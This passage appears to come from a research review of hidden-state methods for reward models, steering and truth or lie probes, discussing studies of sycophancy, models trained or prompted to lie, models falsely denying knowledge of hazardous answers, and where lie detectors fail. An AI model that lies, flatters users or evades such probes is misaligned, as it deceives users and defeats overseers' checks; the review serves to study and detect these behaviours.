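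Huo and colleagues also tested whether MRMBench predicts how useful a reward model is in training. They trained ten reward models, using two base models and five amounts of preference data from 50,000 to 400,000 examples. They then used each to train the same language model with reinforcement learning. For every property, the reward model's accuracy on the harder version of MRMBench correlated above 0.8 with the trained language model's win rate against its starting version.

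The correlation between probe results and win rate is encouraging for MRMBench as a low-compute test, but more data or a better base model could improve both independently. Any other measure that improves with data would then show a similar correlation. A stronger test of MRMBench would compare reward models with the same base model and the same amount of data.

They had more direct success using the hidden states to filter replies during reinforcement learning. For each property, they computed the centres of clusters of example replies, then discarded replies whose hidden states were far from every centre. The trained model won 62.5% of comparisons, against 57.3% with ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of replies at random. They interpret closeness to a centre as a sign that the score relies on that property. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a reply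 far from every centre may just be unlike the examples, which would make its score less trustworthy for any property.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a reward model out of separate features. They kept Gemma 2 9B frozen and used a sparse autoencoder to find 128 features that were active more often on preferred replies and 128 that were active more often on rejected ones. For each reply, they projected the hidden state onto these 256 directions and trained a small network to turn the projections into a score. The network has about 130,000 trainable parameters, while the reward models they compared it with have 39 to 108 million.

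| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Full hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The selected directions were only 1.4 to 2.9 points better than random ones, so information about which reply is preferred must be spread widely enough for a random sample of directions to capture most of it. The selected directions therefore explain less about the preference, even though the reward model works well.

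Liu and colleagues argue that the selected features generalise better. When they used each reward model to filter a language model's own replies for further training, final scores were 0.3 to 1.2 points higher with the selected features than with the full hidden state. They attribute this to the training data and the generated replies differing less in the selected features than in the full hidden state. That may be right, but the differences in score are small.

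### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Raters sometimes want a model to refuse a request and sometimes want it to answer. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied the effect of training one reward model on both preferences. They trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF's helpfulness choices, its separate set of harmlessness choices, or both. The table shows how often the models preferred the right reply on two parts of the XSTest benchmark.

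| Trained on | Should refuse | Should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The models trained on only one set seem to have learned mostly to prefer either refusals or answers, with little regard for the request. To that extent, the two objectives are opposite ends of one scale. The model trained on both sets does worse than each single-set model on that model's own test, but it is the only one that does better than chance on both tests.

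To find where the conflict arises, Tanwar and Atanasova selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data. Setting these neurons to zero in the harmlessness model lowered its accuracy on "should refuse" by 27 points and raised its accuracy on "should respond" by the same amount. They take this as evidence that the neurons support one objective and suppress the other. But simply damaging the model would have much the same effect. A reward model with random scores would get 50% on both tests, so damage would lower the model's 98.7% accuracy on "should refuse" and raise its 5.8% accuracy on "should respond".

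About half of the selected neurons were the same in the helpfulness and harmlessness models, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons per layer. Zeroing the shared neurons in the model trained on both sets reduced accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, while zeroing the unshared ones reduced it by about a point at most. The shared neurons may still not be specific to either objective, because all three models in a comparison start from the same pretrained model and some neurons may be highly active on almost any text.

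The patching experiment is better evidence of a conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova replaced the shared neurons' activations in the mixed model with those from each specialist. They scored the result +1 if both replacements changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.5 for shared neurons and +0.375 for random ones, so the two specialists use the shared neurons differently. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were nearly the same, at −0.039 and +0.088.

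The conflict doesn't have to appear in every reward model. In Skywork, Nadaf found cosines of 0.53 to 0.92 between directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. Some similarity is expected because training moves the preferred reply along w in every category. Still, the result suggests that a larger model with different training data can score these properties along broadly similar directions.

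### Removing a bias from the score

If raters tend to choose longer or more confident replies, a reward model can learn to reward length or confidence. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried to remove such biases from five reward models without retraining them. They found a direction p for each bias by difference in means, scaled it to length one, and projected it out of the final hidden state. For a linear head, the corrected score is

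r′ = w·h + b − (w·p)(p·h)

This is the same as replacing w with w − (w·p)p. For example, if w·p is 0.2 and a long reply projects 10 units further onto p than a short one, the correction lowers the long reply's score by 2 points relative to the short one's. If w·p is zero, the score doesn't depend on p, so the correction changes nothing.

The length comparison used concise correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and verbose ones, averaging 477. It tested whether a reward model preferred each kind to an incorrect solution, which averaged 184 words.

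| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, an older model, could not recognise correct solutions and preferred long ones. The newer models prefer short ones, perhaps because their developers curated the training data to discourage a preference for length. The correction nearly closes the gap in most cases, but barely narrows it for Skywork Llama 8B.

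The correction worked better for hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and the correction almost eliminated this penalty. The corrected models were still sensitive to hedging. On one dataset, Skywork Llama 8B had preferred direct answers to hedged ones in 99% of the questions it could answer correctly and in 87% of those it got wrong. After the correction, these figures were 74% and 23%. The hidden state evidently contained information about whether the answer was right, which the general penalty for hedging had masked.

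Position bias was harder to correct. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across answer positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but the spread barely changed for two of the three Skywork models. Applying all the corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, so they did little harm to overall performance.

The method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to favour replies that agree with the user. Even on questions they could answer correctly without a suggestion, the five reward models preferred a user's wrong answer 24 to 63% of the time. Projecting out a direction for agreement often reduced this, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right. On BigBench, for example, Skywork Qwen 8B's agreement with wrong users fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, and on questions it had got wrong by itself, its agreement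 with users who suggested the right answer fell from 57.0% to 16.8%.

Fein and colleagues distinguish "low-complexity" biases, which a linear correction can reduce, from "high-complexity" ones such as sycophancy. In a second test that supports the distinction, they trained a classifier to detect each bias from the hidden state, removed the classifier's direction, and trained another. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For length in the AllenAI model, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so one direction held nearly all the linearly decodable information about length.

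For sycophancy, the classifiers had to distinguish agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. Their AUC was only 0.49 to 0.77 before any removal, so the final hidden states had at best a moderate linear signal for this distinction, which a correction would need.

Agreement itself may still have a simple representation. But even if a reward model represented it perfectly along one direction p, the correction would subtract as much for agreeing with a user who is right as for agreeing with one who is wrong. When the reward model can't determine the answer on its own, the user's suggestion may be the best evidence available, so removing p would lose useful information. Length is different because the score a correct solution should get hardly depends on its length.

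Overlap between directions can cause a similar loss. If q is the direction for correctness, the correction changes the score's response to correctness from w·q to w·q − (w·p)(p·q). These are equal only if w·p or p·q is zero. A linear correction is therefore safe when the biased property is unimportant in itself and its direction is nearly perpendicular to the useful ones.

Fein and colleagues also classify sensitivity to model style as high-complexity. They measured how much more probable each reply was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The absolute correlations averaged about 0.1, but some were much larger, up to 0.37.

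All five reward models, including those based on Llama and DeBERTa, gave higher scores to replies that were relatively probable under Qwen 2.5 7B. Skywork Qwen 8B's scores correlated more strongly with the style of Llama 3.1 8B (0.17) than with that of Qwen3 8B (0.06). These results don't fit a general bias toward the style of a reward model's own base model. The evidence that style is hard to correct linearly is less direct than for sycophancy, because it comes from classifiers rather than corrected scores. Classifiers detected style with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction didn't consistently lower the AUC.

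### Steering with chosen and rejected replies

The same kind of preference data can also steer an ordinary language model, with no reward model in between. La Cava and Tagarelli call their method PALRS. It works as follows:

1. Sample 100 pairs of chosen and rejected replies about mathematics or programming, and run the model on the replies without the questions.
2. Record hidden states at the template tokens that normally come between an instruction and the model's reply, in layers 30 to 90% of the way through.
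3. At each position and layer, subtract the average rejected state from the average chosen state.
4. Among these differences, select the one with the largest projection onto the average chosen state in its layer.
5. Rescale it to the length of that average state, which gives a vector v.
6. While the model writes, replace the hidden state h at every token in the selected layer with h + αv.

Step 4 favours differences that are both large and well aligned. Hidden states usually get longer with depth, so this criterion probably favours later layers, and the chosen layers were 72 to 88% of the way through the model. The strength α was between 0.2 and 0.8, which makes αv 20 to 80% as long as an average hidden state, a substantial intervention.

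La Cava and Tagarelli tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks).

| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, steered | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 34% | 41% | 38% | 48% |
| Llama 3B | 62% | 70% | 60% | 67% |
| Llama 8B | 72% | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 53% | 15% | 23% |
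| OLMo 7B | 75% | 77% | 52% | 60% |

The gain averages seven points on each benchmark. Side effects on five tests of general knowledge and reasoning were mostly small, but Llama 3B's scores fell by over 5% in relative terms on three of the tests when it was steered for mathematics. At a steering strength of α = 1, performance had clearly deteriorated in every model. For Mistral and Llama 1B, the decline began at around α = 0.4 to 0.6.

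PALRS also equalled or beat DPO and a related method, SimPO, even when those methods used up to 10,000 pairs. Extracting the vector for Llama 8B took about 25 seconds, while DPO took 2,444.

These results are probably too favourable to PALRS. La Cava and Tagarelli used a grid search to choose the random sample of pairs, the token, the layer and the strength, while DPO and SimPO were trained with preset settings for each amount of data. If the search used the benchmark scores, it would also have selected settings that happened to do well on those questions. A useful control would put random vectors through the same search. If the best random vector also gained several points, the method would have less to do with preference than it appears.

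### Steering that depends on the text

PALRS adds the same vector to every hidden state in a layer, regardless of what the model is writing. An alternative is to learn a value function V(h), which estimates from the current hidden state what reward the finished reply will get. One can then move the hidden state in the direction that raises this estimate fastest:

h ← h + η∇V(h)

where η sets the size of the step. RE-Control, which Kong and colleagues introduced in 2024, steers models in this way and treats the writing of a reply as a control problem. If V is linear, with V(h) = w·h + b, then ∇V(h) = w everywhere, and the method reduces to adding a fixed vector. With a non-linear V, the push can differ between an unfinished calculation and a polite greeting. The risk is that V may be inaccurate for hidden states unlike those in its training data, and following its gradient can lead to exactly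 such states.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, instead look for the components that already push the model towards or away from a preferred behaviour. They define a score C for how strongly the model favours the target behaviour over an alternative. For each component they compute

Δ = C(normal output) − C(output set to zero)

A positive Δ means the component supports the target behaviour on this input, and a negative Δ means it opposes that behaviour. Components of both kinds appeared on the same inputs, and changing a single component sometimes reversed the outcome. Training with DPO could weaken the opposing effects but did not reliably remove them. As with other ablations, zeroing a component can produce unusual hidden states, so Δ may not measure exactly what the component does in normal use.

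They then select a few components and learn a small change to each one's output, either a constant vector or a simple linear function of the current output. The training objective has the same form as DPO, except that the reference model is the same model without the changes. The original weights stay fixed, and a user can switch the changes off. The method trains between 256 and 16,384 parameters. 256 parameters would cover a constant 128-entry vector for each of two attention heads.

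Zhang and colleagues report results competitive with DPO on three tasks: answering from a supplied document that contradicts what the model has learned, writing film reviews with a given sentiment, and summarising Reddit posts. They also report further improvements when they applied the method to models already trained with DPO. For the comparison, they used DPO models that others had released and did not match the training data or computation. The results show that small changes to hidden states can achieve a lot, but not which method is better under equal conditions.

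### More helpfulness or more of what raters reward

A higher reward or win rate shows that replies have more of what the raters or judges chose. To show that the replies are more helpful, we also need to see improvement on a measure that doesn't depend on those choices.

PALRS passes this test in one sense, because a program can check answers to GSM8K and HumanEval. But its chosen and rejected replies came from datasets built around correctness. The gains show that steering with a direction fitted to correct and incorrect solutions can increase the number of correct solutions, but they provide little evidence about directions fitted to raters' choices between open-ended replies.

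The evidence is less favourable when the labels do come from human choices. The reward models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained on helpfulness scored the better reply higher in 87% of the easy AlpacaEval pairs. On the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the better-looking answer is the worse one, they did so only 21 to 41% of the time. They had apparently learned to reward the appearance of helpfulness. All of them were small and may have been unable to check whether an answer followed the instructions, so larger models could do better.

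The models trained only on harmlessness scored 64 to 74% on the same adversarial pairs. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to superficially helpful answers. I doubt this, because these models were right on only 18% of the easy AlpacaEval pairs. They may just prefer short or plain replies. That would raise their scores on the adversarial pairs, where Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the better answer is usually shorter.

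Removing one known bias doesn't necessarily make a reward model much better at selecting good replies. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose the best of 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem. Correcting for length cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007, but raised the accuracy of the chosen solutions only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

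## Directions for truth and honesty

Truth is a standard of quality that does not depend on raters. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true even if every rater picks Sydney, so researchers can label thousands of simple statements without collecting opinions. That makes truth useful for testing whether a direction found on one kind of text works on another.

### Truth, belief and honesty

Work on truth directions often merges three labels: whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, and whether the model says what it believes. Suppose a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. A user then tells it to lie, and it answers "Canberra". The new answer is true, but the model doesn't believe it and is being dishonest. Its earlier answer was false but honest. Zou and colleagues drew this distinction in 2023, calling a model truthful if it avoids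 false statements and honest if it asserts what it thinks is true.

Whether a model is lying depends on how its beliefs are defined. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) defines a model's default belief as the position it takes consistently as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, which is checked by sampling five answers to each question. A lie is then any statement that contradicts the default belief, including one the model makes while playing a character. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the model to hold the contrary belief in the situation where it lies. A model playing a flat-earther lies under the first definition, but perhaps not under the second.

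The three labels usually agree on easy facts, because the model has learned the answer and outputs it. A probe trained on such data could track any of them.

### The honesty experiment of 2023

Zou and colleagues gave a chat model one of two instructions, "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world" or the same sentence with "a dishonest person", followed by a factual statement as the model's reply. They recorded hidden states at each token of the statement, subtracted the states under one instruction from those under the other, and took the first principal component of the differences. On new examples, the direction given by this component identified the instruction with over 90% accuracy.

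All the statements were true and each appeared under both instructions, so neither truth nor the model's default belief varied with the instruction. The model also hadn't generated any of the statements. The labels recorded only which instruction was used, so they match honesty only if the model represents whatever follows the second instruction as dishonest.

Zou and colleagues turned the direction into a lie detector by adding up scores from the middle 20 layers at each token. In one test, the model played a student who had received a D- and told the teacher it was a B+. The detector responded to the lie, but also to phrases in which the model discussed whether a lie would raise suspicion, so it may have tracked the topic of dishonesty as well as the act of lying.

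Adding the vector made the model answer truthfully about the world's highest mountain even when the prompt told it to lie, and subtracting it made the model give a false answer where it had been honest. Steering also improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using vectors from prompts that asked for a truthful or an untruthful answer. A fixed vector raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 35.9% to 42.4%. Recomputing the vector for each input raised it to 54.0% but took more than three times as much computation. Directions extracted from instructions can therefore affect whether answers are correct.

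In a separate experiment that measured truth more directly, Zou and colleagues asked about "the amount of truthfulness" in each possible answer and extracted a direction from the hidden states. With the 70-billion-parameter model, this direction picked the right answer to 69.8% of TruthfulQA questions, against 29.9% for the usual method of taking the most probable answer. They concluded that the model often answers falsely despite knowing better. But a popular misconception can be probable text without being the model's considered answer. When they asked the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words, its accuracy was 59.2%, about 11 points below the direction's instead of 40.

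### Why a score can fall below chance

Most later studies report AUROC, the measure called AUC in the previous section. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.2 and 0.5, and two false ones score 0.4 and 0.9. The true statement scores higher in one of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25. Reversing the sign of every score would make it 0.75.

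Guessing gives 0.5, so a score of 0.28 means that the probe ranks statements backwards more often than not. Reversing the sign of the probe's outputs would raise the score to 0.72, so the information is present but has the wrong sign.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this can happen. A model learns a secret bit from its prompt and earns rewards for reporting it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. The true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same in conversations with allies and always opposite in conversations with rivals, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be tracking either. For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that always lied to rivals, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same hidden states.

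The second probe's success rules out the explanation that the model had erased the information to deceive. It doesn't show that the model held a belief, because the bit was written in the prompt and the second probe had about twice as many training examples.

### Transfer between kinds of truth

In February 2026, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, proposed that models contain truth directions of every degree of generality. They tested five types of truth, mainly in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3:

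- definitional ("a triangle has three sides")
- empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level)
- logical (what follows from a premise)
- fictional (Frodo carried the Ring)
- ethical (whether an action is wrong)

They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model a science question to get its own answer, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured one of the options. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the expert's answer. In the honest comparison, the expert favoured the answer the model had already given. The model agreed with the expert in both cases, so agreement alone could not distinguish lies from honest answers.

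The other set, "expectation-inverted" lying, reused the 2023 instruction to act as a dishonest person and followed it with true and false statements. Ying and colleagues reasoned that the user expects falsehoods after this instruction, so they labelled the true statements as lies.

Probes tested on their own domain had AUROCs above 0.95. Probes trained on any one of the five types of truth also worked well on the other four, but mostly failed on the two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. A probe trained on the inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements.

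The labels make that last result less surprising. In the inverted set, "honest" means false, so a probe that learned to recognise truth there would learn it with the sign reversed and score near 0 on ordinary statements. The score of 0.28 suggests that this partly happened. An ordinary truth probe unaffected by the instruction would likewise score near 0 on the inverted set. Its actual score of 0.55 suggests that the instruction changes the hidden states enough to disrupt the probe.

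A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general truth directions exist. But a direction that tracks only the truth of a statement could not succeed on both the ordinary and the inverted sets, because their labels are opposites. The joint probe must also use something else, perhaps whether the statement does what the prompt asked, since a false statement complies with an instruction to be dishonest just as a true one complies with a request for a fact.

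Ying and colleagues also compared the directions themselves, using a version of cosine similarity that takes account of how the hidden states vary:

cos_Σ(v, w) = vᵀΣw / (√(vᵀΣv) √(wᵀΣw))

Here v and w are the directions of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit partly follows from the formula, which equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. If one probe ranks those texts almost perfectly, another whose scores correlate strongly with it will usually rank them well too. The ordinary cosine's poorer fit is more informative, because it shows that two directions can have a cosine near zero and still give nearly the same results. The cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, including the definitional and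 empirical pair, where transfer reached 0.99.

To find more specialised directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, and repeated this several times. They did the same for directions shared by only some domains, then trained probes on single domains using what remained of the hidden states. These probes were still accurate on their own domain but near chance on the others.

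The specialised directions also worked better for steering. On 1,024 factual questions, adding them to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised the log-ratio of right-answer to wrong-answer probability by 0.05 on average, while adding the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The ratio itself changed by only about 5 to 7%. The general direction may have done worse because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, since the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm.

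### Post-training and sycophancy

Ying and colleagues repeated the transfer test on models before and after post-training. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The directions for ordinary truth and for sycophantic lying were also less similar in the chat models.

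They suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but the experiment shows only that the two changes occur together. Post-training could make a model more agreeable and move these directions through separate mechanisms. The shift is also less robust in Qwen models, where it appeared only with stronger regularisation of the probes. Sycophantic lying remains detectable after post-training, since a probe trained on examples of it still worked well in the chat model.

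### Negation and harder questions

Even within plain factual statements, a direction's meaning can depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (April 2026). The probes were almost perfect from layer 4 on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", meaning that they scored the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. By the middle layers, they ranked both kinds of statement correctly.

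This is probably because the early probes detect only whether the city and country belong together, which gives the wrong answer whenever the statement is negated. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that reverses under negation and how much lay along one that does not. At layer 7, the first direction accounted for about 38% and the second for about 10%. The shares were equal at layer 12, and the second direction had the larger share after that.

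*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) separates truth from wording in another way, by comparing Marks and Tegmark's truth probes with classifiers trained only on short word sequences. When trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish translations, the word-based classifier scored 0.49 and the probes scored 0.97, so wording can't explain that transfer. But when trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, the word-based classifier scored 0.00, the probe on a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, and the probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55. The smaller model's probe behaved much as if it had learned the wording.

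Poulis and colleagues then made the questions harder. One task was to judge whether exactly two of five listed cities were in Germany. A probe trained on this task scored 0.82, but one trained on the two-city version, which needs no real counting, scored only 0.57. Arithmetic scores also fell as the number of operations grew from one to three. A probe trained on two-operation sums scored below 0.65 on three-operation sums.

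Some of these failures may reflect what information the model has more than how it represents truth. Poulis and colleagues labelled statements by the correct answer and did not check whether the model could compute it. If the model can't compute a sum without writing out the steps, no probe should find the answer in its hidden states. This doesn't explain the failure on the five-city task, because a probe trained on that task could recover the information.

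Adding the question "Is the following correct?" also changed the directions. For simple facts, the directions found with and without the question were almost perpendicular, though the results on ordinary cosines above make this weak evidence. The transfer tests are better evidence. When Poulis and colleagues added the question, the accuracy of probes for simple facts fell sharply in some layers. However, a probe trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred weakly to facts without the question, but averaged 0.96 when both training and test prompts included an instruction to evaluate the statement. All four models in the study had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

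### Training data that separates truth from its companions

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether truth and lie probes detect truth or something that usually accompanies it. They had models answer questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and as an ordinary assistant. They placed both answers after the same character prompt, so a probe could not tell them apart by the prompt. A separate "compliance" test reversed the usual link between telling the truth and following instructions. A model asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets would give either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

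The table gives AUROCs for five probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Zou and colleagues) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| True and false statements, some negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
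| New mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes almost always rank the compliant wrong answer above the correct one. For the honesty direction, this is consistent with its training label, which was an instruction.

The new training mixture contains simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, plus questions where the prompt tells the model to answer wrongly. Von Klinski and colleagues fill in both the right and wrong answers to these questions and label them by correctness, so the true answer goes against the prompt and is less probable than the false one. The perfect compliance score is unsurprising because the training data included the same kind of conflict. The score of 0.976 is more impressive because the characters were not in the probe's training data. It also stayed above 0.900 on two Gemma models. Contrast-consistent search left unresolved whether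 a probe follows the model's default belief or a character's, and suitable labels seem to solve much of that problem.

Other confounds remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the study's tests for known confounds but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

Bhandari and colleagues tried a different control on answers that the models wrote themselves. In November 2026, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, took right and wrong answers to trivia questions and added either "True" or "False" after each one. The probe had to say whether the added word was correct:

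| Model's answer | "True" added | "False" added |
|---|---|---|
| Right | yes | no |
| Wrong | no | yes |

Every answer appears equally often with each label, so its length or style alone does not predict the label. The added word alone does not predict it either. Predicting the label requires knowing both the word and whether the answer is correct.

Across three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, small neural networks trained on this task had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second dataset and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third. They beat conventional correct-or-incorrect probes in five of six transfers, although the conventional probes had done better on the original dataset for two of the three models. Conventional probes would produce this pattern if they relied on cues specific to a dataset. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

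The networks also usually beat linear probes, and Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single direction misses part of the signal. The task itself could produce this gap because, as with negated statements, no weighted sum of the answer's correctness and the added word gives the pattern in the table, while a small network can easily combine the two. A fairer test would fit linear probes directly to correctness and then compare transfer.

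Models often get only modest scores when judging their own answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten visible features of a generated answer predict its correctness at least as well as hidden-state probes do. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over prompt features. Models often make mistakes because they lack the relevant knowledge, and their hidden states may not mark those answers as mistakes.

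### Lies about what the model knows

Honesty is hardest to isolate when a lie and an honest answer use the same words. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied models that deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model knows the answer and honest otherwise. Most of the lies in the dataset were denials, so flagging every denial gave an AUROC of 0.916. A standard probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.12 on Llama 3.3 70B.

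Al Zami and colleagues removed the wording cue by comparing only replies with exactly that sentence. On Llama, these were 78 lies and 112 honest denials, and directions based on honest and deceptive characters separated them no better than random directions did. They also built a "knowledge direction" by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated lies from honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. It may partly track the type of question, because a text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time.

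This approach at least measures what a model knows separately from what it says. But a model trained to say false things may have no contrary belief left to detect. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on right answers and another on wrong ones. Probes could distinguish the copies almost perfectly, but scored near chance when Zolfaghari rephrased the questions. Fine-tuning also left a strong trace in the hidden states regardless of what the training data contained.

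To address this problem, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to lie, each of which revealed in its written reasoning the belief it then denied. Detectors based on hidden states or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie, where 0.50 is chance. A language model given the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

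### One general direction or many local ones

The success of probes trained on many domains has two possible explanations. The model may have a general truth direction alongside more specific ones, as Ying and colleagues propose. Or it may have only local directions, which a probe trained on a broad dataset adds together.

A probe trained on two domains together can separate true from false statements perfectly even if the model has no truth direction shared between them. Suppose true and false statements lie at a₁ and −a₁ in one domain and at a₂ and −a₂ in the other, where a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular and have length one. The probe w = a₁ + a₂ gives +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one in both domains. In a third domain, whose direction a₃ is perpendicular to both, the same probe always gives 0.

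To decide between the explanations, we therefore have to test whether a probe transfers to a domain it wasn't trained on. For simple facts, the evidence favours a shared direction. A probe trained only on definitions worked on empirical facts, so its success didn't come from averaging across the two domains. The probe from von Klinski and colleagues transferred from elementary facts to characters with false beliefs. Such a direction can also keep working after further training. In *Social Priors* (2026), a truth direction fitted once to Qwen3-32B had AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00 on new statements in 15 adapted versions of the model.

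For sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, averaging explains the joint result just as well. Probes trained on ordinary truths barely detect either kind of lying, and the joint direction didn't steer factual answers in the right way. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of domain-specific ones, and that only the domain-specific ones influence the output. Training on every domain except sycophancy and then testing on sycophancy would be more informative than training on all domains.

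Even the shared direction for simple facts may not be specific to truth. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on a model's choices between tasks (described in the next section), and it also separates true statements from false ones. It is unclear, too, whether the shared direction tracks truth or the model's belief. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the assistant answered wrongly, so the labels for truth and belief always agreed in their test. Statements that a model is consistently mistaken about would distinguish the two.

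## Directions for what the model itself prefers

Unlike a truth probe, which can be trained on labels from an encyclopaedia, a preference probe needs labels from the model's own behaviour. Researchers therefore offer the model many pairs of options and record which it picks. They then turn the choices into one number per option, called a utility, and look for a direction that predicts the utilities.

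### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders, so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out. Their formula treats the utility of an option x as varying from one choice to the next, with mean μ_x and standard deviation σ_x:

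P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the square root is fixed at one, the formula becomes Φ(μ_x − μ_y), an S-shaped curve much like the Bradley-Terry formula. Fitting by maximum likelihood means finding the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. In the simpler version, these utilities maximise the sum, over all pairs, of

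n_xy log Φ(μ_x − μ_y) + n_yx log Φ(μ_y − μ_x)

where n_xy is the number of times the model chose x over y.

Suppose a model can write a story, solve an equation or format a table. In 100 trials per pair, it chooses the story over the equation, the equation over the table, and the story over the table 70 times each. A rate of 70% corresponds to a utility difference of 0.52. The two comparisons with the equation therefore imply that the story is 1.05 above the table and would be chosen 85% of the time, but the direct comparison implies a difference of only 0.52. The best fit is a compromise between these differences, with utilities of 0.35 for the story, 0 for the equation and −0.35 for the table when the average is set to zero. These utilities predict rates of 64%, 64% and 76% for the three comparisons.

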